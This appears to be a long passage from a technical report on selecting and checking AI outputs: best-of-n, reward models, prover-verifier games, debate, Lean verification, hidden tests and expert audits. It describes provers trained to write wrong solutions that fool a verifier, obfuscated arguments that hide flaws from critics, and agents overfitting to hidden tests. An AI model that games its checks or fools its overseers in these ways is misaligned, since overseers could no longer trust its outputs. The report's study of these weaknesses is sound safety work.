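Best-of-n with a smaller n, soft best-of-n and quantilization all favour higher scores to some degree. When convincing errors outscore correct answers, these rules therefore can't bring the ratio of convincing errors to correct answers below the generator's own, which is 2 to 30 in the earlier example. The inspector in that example misses every convincing error but catches all other errors, so at least 6% of the accepted answers will be wrong, which is the rate for single samples.

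Quantilization with $q = 0.32$ raises accuracy from 30% to 94% and keeps the share of answers with undetected errors at 6%, while best-of-8 raises that share to 16%. The inspector misses every error that remains under quantilization, but the method is still useful because someone who acts on accepted answers is no worse off than with single samples and has to reject far fewer answers.

Voting and unfamiliarity penalties can reduce the undetected share further because they use information other than the score. In the example, Majority of the Bests cuts it to 0.4%. But the errors that remain may be harder to notice. A wrong answer that wins a vote is one the generator gives often, so the rejected candidates and a second model may both seem to confirm it. An error that survives the unfamiliarity penalty resembles the generator's usual output. If the laundry solution had ended with the required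 marker, it might have stayed at the top, and a reader would have had one less reason to question it.

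## Training checkers on convincing errors, and adding critics and debate

Training can correct some of the selector's mistakes that selection rules only work around. In the three-type example, if the selector learns to recognise nine in ten of the convincing errors, the accuracy of best-of-8 rises from 81% to 93%. The inspector still misses every convincing error, but the undetected share falls from 16% to 2% because the selector now removes most of those errors first.

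### Labelling the errors that get past the selector

Convincing errors are rare, so reading random solutions is a slow way to find them. In the three-type example, a labeller would have to read about 1,000 solutions to find 20. With an answer key, a system can generate 1,000 solutions, discard those with the right answer and show the labeller the 20 highest-scoring of the rest, nearly all of which would be convincing errors.

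Lightman and colleagues collected most of their 800,000 step labels this way, in ten rounds. In each round, they ranked new solutions with their best process reward model and had people label the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. They then retrained the model on the latest labels. A wrong final answer means that at least one step is wrong, so a high score shows that the model has misjudged something. The model still saw plenty of good steps, because 74% of the steps in these rounds were correct even though only 13% of the solutions reached the right answer.

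Human labels were too expensive for a controlled comparison, so the team used its large reward model as the labeller and trained smaller models on its labels. A small selector scored 1,000 solutions per problem. In the sets chosen for labelling, 80% were the highest-scoring wrong solutions and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. By comparing the slopes of two fitted lines, the team estimated that this selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random solutions.

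The team also tried retraining the small selector between rounds, as it had done with the human labels. Training became unstable for reasons the researchers could not diagnose, and the resulting models were no better. Their experiments therefore support labelling convincing errors, but not repeatedly retraining the selector.

The large reward model solved 78.2% of 500 competition problems, and its lead over majority voting widened as the number of candidates grew. This is encouraging because the lead would tend to shrink in a larger search if the model had many exploitable blind spots. But the only large model the team trained on random solutions was an outcome reward model, which learned from final answers instead of step labels. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the choice of training examples contributed.

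This method looks for errors that change the final answer, so it would mostly miss solutions like candidate D in the Jeff and Brad problem, which reaches 80 by irrelevant arithmetic. Labels from formal proof software can cover such cases. In *LeanPRM*, a verifier trained on labels from Lean beat one trained on Lightman and colleagues' labels on four of five benchmarks, with the same base model and number of training updates. The older labels come from problems with short answers, though, so some of that lead may come from training on proofs.

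### A generator that tries to fool the verifier

Lightman and colleagues searched for convincing errors among the ordinary outputs of a fixed generator. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues instead trained a generator to write them, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They call the generator a prover and the selector a verifier. Both models were from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size, measured by training compute. The problems all had known answers and came from GSM8K and a synthetic extension of it.

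Each round of the game has two stages:

1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. It sees equal numbers of both, drawn from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning, with a prompt that assigns it one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a high reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a high reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

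The new solutions then join the verifier's training data. Both models restart from their original weights in every round, so only the data changes.

Let $V'$ be a solution's score minus the average score of its batch. A solution suits its role if it is correct and helpful, or wrong and sneaky. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits its role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0. \end{cases}$$

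This puts persuasiveness ahead of correctness. A helpful solution that is correct but slightly less convincing than average gets −1, while a wrong one with $V' = 0.1$ gets only −0.1. Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put the role first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, so the verifier could classify solutions by style instead of by finding the error.

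The sneaky prover's early mistakes were crude. In one solution, it added 45 and 90 to get 110, then subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. Three rounds later, its solution to a problem about buying paint contained only one error. It calculated that covering 1,150 square feet, at 400 square feet per gallon, takes 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875, so it concluded that four gallons were needed when three would have been enough.

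The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. The team tested this by training separate attackers for up to 8,000 steps. After the first round, no attacker succeeded against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, but verifiers a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the last round. The training also improved best-of-n selection, as the verifier got better at picking a correct solution from pools in which half the solutions were wrong.

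When the verifier was a tenth the size of the one in the main experiment, training was unstable and produced rambling solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. If so, this would be a problem for systems that use one model as both generator and selector.

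### The effect on human checkers

Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, giving them 45 seconds for each. Half the solutions were correct, and the researchers left out problems that a prover always or never solved. They call the result legibility, although it is closer to what this report calls inspectability.

As a baseline, the team trained a prover only to reach correct answers. It became the most accurate prover, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People judged them less accurately and more slowly than the untrained prover's solutions. Training on a perfect measure of correctness can therefore make solutions harder to inspect if the measure ignores how they are written.

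The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, people judged them about as well as the untrained prover's, and many more of the helpful prover's solutions were correct. But the helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They think it may be avoidable if one model solves the problem in whatever way works best and another rewrites the solution for readers.

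People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. This suggests that errors selected to fool a small model can fool people too, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot with ten people. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their accuracy. A user would normally see only the helpful prover's work, and the main study found that its errors and correct solutions became easier to tell apart.

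The sneaky role seems to matter for this result. When the researchers trained the prover on the verifier's score alone and retrained the verifier after each round, the verifier generally became more robust, but people's accuracy did not change significantly in the same flawed pilot. All these experiments used easy mathematics with known answers, and the researchers expect the method to be less useful where such answers are hard to get.

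### An opponent that spoils correct steps

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, apply a similar idea to single steps. Their generator rewrites a correct step from a worked solution to make it wrong. A process reward model then judges whether the step is correct. The reward model gets 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The generator gets 1 if the step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the reward model catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct.

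This needs no human step labels. A program compares the original and rewritten steps, checking the algebra, numbers and units, and requires them to have similar wording and length. Half of the reward model's training examples are correct steps, and the rest come from current and past versions of the generator, so that the reward model can still detect old errors.

One problem in the paper involves a die with the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd faces double, and if it is even, the even faces halve. The problem asks for the chance of a 2 on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly found a chance of 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then averaged them to get 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the right answer is 2/9.

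Juneja and colleagues report that selection with their reward model was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than with the strongest earlier one, averaged over five benchmarks and four generators. They report a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, which is unlike the training data. The individual results in their paper suggest smaller gains, about 2.3 points on average and about 3 on JEEBench, although they do support a gain of about 5 points on olympiad problems. On MATH-500, which resembles the training data, the new model did slightly worse than the earlier one.

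The system drew at most five candidates per step in these tests, so the results don't show whether the reward model would remain reliable in a search over hundreds, where rare errors matter more.

The generator also limits what the reward model learns. In one case, the reward model accepted a solution that applied a theorem about alternating sums to a sum whose signs do not alternate from term to term. The team thinks its generator has trouble producing errors of this kind. The generator also has to replace each step with one of similar length, so it can't leave a step out, which Park and colleagues found was the hardest kind of error for people and models to notice. A larger generator may produce a wider range of errors, and increasing its size improved accuracy more than increasing the size of the reward model.

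### What a critic can add

Even a well-trained selector has to find each error by itself unless a critic points it out. A scorer might overlook the bad division in candidate B, but if a critic writes that 100 divided by 5 is 20, the scorer only has to check one calculation.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, after which a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Because one system can win only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

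*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a program. One system writes the change and a second reviews it for faults. The reviewer claims that a function gives the wrong result on a certain input, and the first system traces the function to defend it. The dispute narrows to one call to a software library, then to which version of the library is installed. A person can check the version without reading the whole program.

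A critic can also attack correct answers, and a persuasive attack may cause the judge to reject them. Debate works only if correct answers are usually easier to defend than wrong ones.

### Arcadia's experiments with search and debate

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n to test whether a critic makes selection more reliable. In the simplest version, a proposer writes a solution and a judge model estimates the probability that it is correct. Another version adds a critic that must argue that the solution is wrong. The longest version also requires the proposer to defend the solution in a rebuttal.

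The experiment runs a search inside a search. Let $J(a, c)$ be the judge's probability that solution $a$ is correct after reading critique $c$. With $m$ random critiques, the value of a solution is the average score it receives after the most damaging one:

$$V_m(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{j \le m} J(a, c_j)\right].$$

The system then takes $n$ random solutions and returns the one with the highest $V_m$. Raising $n$ optimises the proposer, and raising $m$ optimises the critic. At $m = 1$, every critique counts equally.

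For example, suppose the judge alone scores candidate B at 0.93 and candidate A at 0.90, so B wins. Two critiques of A contain no serious objections and lower its score to 0.85 and 0.80. One critique of B is vague and lowers its score to 0.88, while another points out the bad division and lowers it to 0.10. A now wins whether each candidate's scores are averaged (0.83 to 0.49) or only its most damaging critique counts (0.80 to 0.10). Optimising the critic would matter more if only one critique in 50 mentioned the division, because B's average would then hardly change.

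Arcadia's main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as proposer and critic, and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model, as judge. For each question, the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question therefore involved over 50,000 texts and cost about $500, plus about $3 for the judge. The researchers could then use these pools to calculate the effect of different values of $n$ and $m$ without generating anything new.

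The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about patterns in coloured grids) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean). The team chose questions that Sonnet solved in more than 5% but at most 60% of eight attempts, so that selection could improve accuracy.

With the judge alone, more selection lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench even as the judge's approval rose. On ARC, more selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

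Adding a critic generally raised accuracy and reduced overfitting to the judge on LiveCodeBench and Lean. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC. On Lean, it lowered accuracy but raised the judge's approval, as one would expect if the proposer was persuading the judge to accept bad proofs.

Debates are longer than single solutions, so the extra text might explain the gains. To test this, the team gave the proposer a reasoning budget equal to the length of the longest debate. On LiveCodeBench and ARC, debate still did better. On Lean, the extra reasoning helped more than debate did.

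### Why stronger critics made little difference

Choosing the most damaging critiques did not clearly change accuracy in any of the three domains. The team can't rule out a small effect, because the estimates get noisier as selection narrows to fewer critiques. A follow-up analysis posted with the results found that averaging over many critiques helped a lot, while picking the strongest one added little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. Averaging probably gives a steadier score because a single critique may mislead the judge.

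A stronger critic can catch an error that a weaker one misses, as happened on one LiveCodeBench question. The task was to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree, and the proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. The weaker critic tested the case of a centre point with two neighbours, wrongly calculated an average of 6 moves, and concluded that the formula happened to match. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. The stronger critic calculated the correct average of 4 moves for the same case, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

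Arcadia presents this as a successful counterexample, but both critiques got the number wrong. The first move reaches one neighbour, and reaching the other then takes four moves on average, so the correct answer is 5. The formula is wrong, but the judge rejected it because of a calculation that was also wrong. The judge could presumably have rejected a correct formula because of a miscalculation stated just as confidently.

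On another question, even the best critiques contained no counterexample. The program searched for the lowest cost with a method that works only if costs fall steadily and then rise. The critic correctly objected that rounding could break this pattern, but the program gave the right result on every input the critic tried. Optimising the critic lowered accuracy on this question.

The researchers list several reasons for caution. Best-of-n treats each question separately, so it can't reveal tricks that a proposer might learn in training and use on every question. They took the judge's verdict from a single word of output, although letting the judge reason on LiveCodeBench improved its results without a critic and otherwise changed little. They turned off Sonnet's reasoning to save money, so the critic often listed several false flaws before it found a real one, which may have led the judge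 to give its criticisms less weight. They did not vary the debaters' prompts, and they used few questions. The overall trends were similar on thirty randomly chosen questions and in tests with other models.

### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

Earlier studies also used best-of-n to make debaters more persuasive. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues put placeholder text in one debater's turn and chose the other debater's argument based on the judge's response. Kenton and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to choose the most persuasive argument. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and measured how often the judge's verdict was right (judge accuracy), whereas Arcadia measured how often the selected solution was right (proposer accuracy).

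The two measures can differ widely. Suppose 30% of solutions are correct, and a judge rates each correct one 90% likely to be right and each wrong one 60%. If the judge accepts everything above 50%, it accepts every solution and is only 30% accurate. But it ranks every correct solution above every wrong one, so best-of-10 selection picks a correct one 97% of the time.

A judge can also be right about 98% of single samples and still select mostly wrong answers at n = 100, as in the three-type example. Proposer accuracy is the more relevant measure for a system that selects its answers, while judge accuracy matters more for an inspector who has to accept or reject a single answer.

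The evidence on whether debate makes judges more accurate is mixed. Kirchner and colleagues cite a study by Khan and colleagues in which optimising debaters for persuasiveness helped non-expert judges, both human and model, and an earlier one by Parrish and colleagues (2022) in which debate did not help people with limited time. Much of this work used questions about a story, where debaters could support their claims with verified quotations. A debater defending a flawed proof or research plan may have no quotation that would settle the dispute.

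### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

A critic can expose only the errors it can find. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report from tests with human debaters and judges that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument and had no solution to it.

For example, suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to confirm that the number is not prime, so they know that one of the 1,000 claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. If the rules require the opponent to name the false claim, the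 opponent can only guess.

In this case, the opponent could win by presenting the test as a separate argument, if the rules allow it. Often there may be no such shortcut. Objecting that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't help the judge, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

Requiring every detail to be written out would avoid the problem, but the result may be too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system can sometimes check a short computation whose human-readable version would be impossibly long. Debate therefore has to divide a question into smaller ones and examine only a few, which makes obfuscated arguments possible.

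Search could produce such arguments even if nobody intends to deceive. A system that selects solutions after criticism removes the errors its critic can find, so a growing share of the remaining errors are ones the critic cannot find. The LiveCodeBench program with the unreliable search method is a mild case. The critic identified the type of flaw and could not show where it caused a wrong result, but a larger set of tests could.

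It is unclear how often this would happen. Best-of-n can select an obfuscated argument only if the generator already writes some, but training the generator against a critic could make them common. Search also doesn't always favour long arguments. In experiments by Snell and colleagues and by Cinquin and colleagues, tree search often returned short solutions, though those systems had no critic.

### Prover-estimator debate

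Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose debate rules under which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. A prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one of these claims, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and has to show this as the debate continues on that claim.

In the prime number example, the estimator could say that each range has a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. One range does contain a factor, but the prover doesn't know which, so it can't reliably identify an estimate that is much too high or too low, and the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, without using much more computation than the prover, an estimator can always find probabilities that the prover can't reliably fault.

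However, these rules can also reject true claims. If the number were prime, every probability should be 100%, and an estimate of 99.9% would be off by only a tenth of a percentage point. But probabilities of 99.9% for all 1,000 claims are also compatible with exactly one of them always being false, so the argument depends on a difference too small for the debate to settle.

The method therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on very small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Suppose a conclusion holds as long as at least 900 of 1,000 pieces of evidence are sound. If each piece has a 99.9% chance of being sound, one fails on average. The chance that more than 100 fail is below 1%, even if the failures are related, so small doubts about each piece barely affect the conclusion.

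With these rules, an honest prover with a stable argument made of solvable parts can win against any dishonest estimator. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the prover's argument is unstable or obfuscated. Instability therefore makes the method less useful but not less safe. The prover needs only one stable argument, and training would reward it for finding one.

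These guarantees are mathematical and depend on idealised assumptions, including a judge that can answer the smallest questions correctly. They describe the best strategies in the debate, which ordinary training may not find. The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. It defines stability using the probability of each smaller claim on its own, where the preprint used conditional probabilities.

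Stability may be a reasonable requirement for a research plan or a legal argument, where several independent pieces of evidence can support a conclusion. It seems less suited to a long chain of reasoning in which every step must hold, because a small doubt about each step can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If a program can check every step exactly, as Lean can with a formal proof, those doubts disappear and the chain can be as long as necessary.

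## Checks that play no part in the selection

A critic or a retrained verifier can help a system choose better outputs, but its approval of the chosen output is then weak evidence of correctness, because the system chose that output partly for having its approval. A check is more informative the less the system selected outputs for passing it.

### A second inspector

In the version of the three-type example where convincing errors outscore correct answers, suppose a second inspector accepts every correct answer, rejects every ordinary error and catches half of the convincing errors, independently of the selector. The developer can use this inspector to check only the winner, or can add its verdict to the selection score so that any candidate it rejects ranks no higher than an ordinary error.

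The table gives percentages of all questions. An uncaught error is a convincing error that the system returns and the second inspector, if there is one, accepts.

| n | Uncaught, no second inspector | Uncaught, held back | Uncaught, added to score | Correct, held back | Correct, added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.9% | 7.5% | 7.7% | 80.5% | 87.1% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 43.4% | 63.4% | 13.3% | 36.6% |
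| 300 | 99.8% | 49.9% | 95.1% | 0.2% | 4.9% |

When the inspector is kept out of the selection, it halves the uncaught errors at every pool size n. When its verdict is part of the selection score, the reduction is 48% at n = 8, 27% at n = 100 and 5% at n = 300. Errors that fool both the selector and the inspector make up 1% of samples, and if the pool contains even one, such an error is selected.

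Adding the verdict to the score still helps the system return more correct answers, and a slightly smaller share of the accepted answers is wrong (8.1% instead of 8.5% at n = 8). But the developer loses a clear warning that the search has gone too far. A held-back inspector rejects 12% of the winners at n = 8 and 43% at n = 100. An inspector whose verdict is in the score rejects 5% at n = 8 and almost none at n = 100, although 63% of the answers at n = 100 are wrong. A developer with two spare inspectors could add one to the score and hold back the other.

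A held-back check can also become part of the selection even if nobody changes the score. If the user reruns the search at n = 100 every time the inspector rejects the result, every question eventually gets an accepted answer, and 77% of those answers are wrong. To prevent this, the user has to do something other than rerun the search after a rejection, such as hand the question to a person.

### What a proof assistant checks

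Good style can't help a faulty proof pass a proof assistant such as Lean. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks each inference against basic logical axioms. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Apart from such bugs, Lean's verdict on validity stays reliable even when the system uses it to select proofs.

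Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, notes that a proof assistant establishes a formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used. Someone still has to decide whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The claim that some natural number equals itself minus one is therefore provable in Lean, although it is false in ordinary arithmetic.

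If the model also writes the formal statement, selection can favour mistakes in that statement. Suppose a model translates a hard theorem correctly in 95% of attempts and proves the correct version 1% of the time. In the other 5% it drops a condition, and it proves the resulting easier statement half the time. A system that keeps trying until Lean accepts a proof will return a proof of the wrong statement about 72% of the time.

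The remedy is for a person to approve the formal statement before the search begins, which usually takes much less reading than the proof would. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times. Nobody can read that much, but an inspector who trusts the kernel needs to read only the statement and the definitions it depends on.

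Even a short statement can be disputed. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that the proof also passed checkers that community members had built. The article reports that mathematicians disagree about whether the proof answers the original question. More checkers can't resolve that dispute, because they only test the proof's logic.

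Formal checking has become much faster. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes formalising a 145-page paper of his own in about 36 hours. As checking gets faster, developers have more reason to put both translation and checking inside the search, which can then select mistranslations.

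### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release includes Lean versions of many of the proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company also warned that some results without a Lean version could contain issues.

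The warning proved justified the next day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error, which a complete Lean proof could not have contained, invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The formal statement of one major result, about where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function, so a mismatch is unlikely. Other results have longer chains of dependence. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, for example,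 relies on two other new results from the same release, both unconfirmed. If a formal version took those two results as assumptions, Lean would confirm only that the conclusion follows from them.

The extent of formal verification also seems to vary by field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found only one with formal verification. One reason may be that Lean's libraries covered little of some areas. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* quotes a mathematician who describes algebraic geometry, on which much number theory depends, as a "huge black hole" in formalised mathematics. The company Axiom Math has since converted about 7,654 pages of algebraic geometry and related subjects into some 16 million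 lines of Lean.

Proof assistants are best suited to mathematics. A legal memo or a business plan has no agreed axioms, and its main weaknesses may be in factual claims that a proof assistant cannot check.

### Hidden tests for code

A developer can give a coding agent some of the tests for a task and keep the rest hidden until the agent submits a program. The hidden tests work like the second inspector. They are most useful when the visible tests are incomplete and faulty programs pass them, as happened in the resampling experiments described earlier.

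In the earlier example of a hard task, each attempt had a 1% chance of being correct and a 3% chance of being wrong but passing the visible tests. Suppose hidden tests catch two-thirds of those faulty programs. If the agent submits the first program that passes the visible tests, it delivers a correct program 25% of the time and a faulty one that the hidden tests miss 25% of the time. The hidden tests reject the other 50%. If the agent can resubmit until a program passes the hidden tests, it delivers a correct program 50% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time. If a correct program scores 1, a faulty one −4 and a rejected one 0, resubmission lowers the average score from −0.75 to −1.5.

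An agent that sees which hidden test failed can write code for that case alone. Even an overall pass or fail result reveals a little about the tests each time, and a developer who compares many versions of an agent on the same hidden tests is selecting versions that do well on those particular tests. Developers therefore have to replace hidden tests as well as write them and keep them secret, and replacing them is the main burden. If the same person writes the visible and hidden tests from a mistaken reading of the task, programs that share the mistake will pass both sets.

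For many tasks, nobody knows how to write such a check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open research problems includes only those whose solutions a program can verify, so it leaves out questions that need a written proof, unless that proof is formal.

### Keeping the rejected candidates

A system could attach to its answer a short record of the number of candidates and the spread of their answers and scores. For the AIME problem discussed earlier, this record would show that only one of the 200 candidates gave the returned answer. If the developer also keeps the rejected chains of thought, an auditor can rerun the selection with fewer candidates or a different selector and see whether the answer changes.

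Statisticians have a similar problem with multiple comparisons. A researcher who tests 100 useless drugs at the usual 5% threshold should expect about five to appear to work, so a reader who hears only about those five will be misled. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. At 0.05% per test, the chance of even one false positive among the 100 is at most 5%. By the same calculation, convincing errors must make up no more than about 0.05% of samples to keep the chance of drawing one in best-of-100 at 5%.

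The researcher sets the false positive rate by choosing a threshold, whereas a developer has to estimate how often a generator writes convincing errors. Readers therefore need this estimate as well as n, and the estimate is of little use without n.

OpenAI has moved some way towards this kind of reporting. In August 2026, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results", and Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had tried without success. For the October release, OpenAI disclosed that it had posed roughly 4,000 problems. This total affects how many of the published results could be wrong. If the model wrote convincing wrong proofs for 2% of 4,000 problems, there would be 80 of them, enough to account for more than a fifth of 372 published results, compared with only eight if it had posed 400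 problems.

The count doesn't give the model's failure rate, because the problems without a published result may include minor successes as well as failures. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, argues that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

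OpenAI has disclosed less about the attempts within each problem. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland said people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model to replicate them. Even if OpenAI's claim is right, a single agent can try and discard many approaches before it writes anything up.

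Some research teams already keep full pools of candidates, as in the Gemini and Arcadia experiments. The public descriptions of the consumer products discussed earlier don't mention giving users anything similar.

Storing the text costs little, but reading it takes time, and companies may not want competitors to train on their models' reasoning. Showing the spread of answers also gives developers a reason to make the candidates agree, which they could do by lowering the temperature, without making the answers more accurate.

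### Checking small steps separately

The research organisation Ought proposed supervising the process of reasoning instead of its outcomes. The system breaks a question into small steps and answers each in a separate model call that doesn't include the wider context. To find out whether a medical paper used a placebo, and which one, a first call might pick out the passages about the control group, a second might check whether each passage mentions a placebo, and a third might identify it. The software records each call's input and output, so a person can find the step where the answer went wrong.

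Separating the steps makes a persuasive overall story less useful, because the checker judges each step on its own input. The model is also less able to bias a step towards a conclusion it can't see. Ought wanted to avoid optimising the whole chain for its final result, for much the same reason that some developers don't grade reasoning during training.

If each step in a 20-step chain has a 1% chance of being wrong, 18% of chains contain an error. Checks that catch 90% of wrong steps reduce the share of chains with an uncaught error to 2%. But false alarms also add up. A checker that accepts a correct step 98% of the time approves every step of a correct 20-step chain only 67% of the time.

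Mahdavi and colleagues found this pattern when they had a model split proofs into steps, judge each one and accept a proof only if every step passed. The proofs it accepted were more often correct than when it judged whole proofs, but it rejected so many correct proofs that its overall accuracy fell. Formal proofs avoid the problem because the checks are exact. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how proof checkers let people split a problem into pieces, solve them separately and put them back together with confidence. In ordinary prose, splitting a problem can leave out a step even when every piece is right, and missing steps are hard to notice.

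A more basic objection is that some knowledge is easier to use than to justify. An experienced mechanic may recognise a failing engine by its sound but be unable to list the steps behind the diagnosis. A system limited to steps it can spell out would lose that knowledge and might do worse than one that answers directly. The objection is weaker for proofs and programs, because a system can use intuition to find them and the checker needs only the finished result.

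Separate calls and separate checks also use more compute than a single answer. Once every step has a verdict, developers may be tempted to generate several versions of each step and keep the one that scores best. The step checker then becomes a process reward model guiding a tree search, with the weaknesses described earlier.

### Random audits by experts

All these checks can miss errors, and a developer can estimate how many by giving experts a random sample of outputs and ample time to examine them. The developer can sample from everything the system returns to estimate the error rate after selection, or only from outputs that ordinary inspectors accepted to estimate what share of those contain undetected errors.

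Suppose experts audit 50 of the roughly 216 results in OpenAI's release that had no Lean proof, and find serious errors in five. The estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. If they audit 200 outputs from a system and find no errors, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. An audit of this size can't rule out an error that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, however harmful.

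The sample has to be random. Within days of OpenAI's release, 17 manuscripts (2.4% of the total) had been withdrawn or repaired. That percentage isn't an estimate of the error rate, because readers chose which manuscripts to examine and had not yet examined most of the rest.

Even a small audit can correct a very misleading impression. In First Proof, a test of ten research problems, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable. Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, so the 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. Checking the proofs was also hard. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid of the First Proof team says the models made mistakes no human who understood the terms would make. The team planned to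 hire anonymous mathematicians as reviewers for the second round.

The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that even after years of review, expert referees could not certify the whole of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it. An audit should therefore report how many outputs the experts could not settle, instead of counting them as correct.

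Because audits are expensive, developers will want to use the results for more than measurement. Suppose a developer audits 50 outputs from each of five versions of a system and releases the version with the fewest errors. If all five have a true error rate of 10%, the chosen version's measured error rate will be about 5% on average. This is the winner's curse again, so the developer needs to audit a fresh random sample of that version's outputs to measure its error rate.
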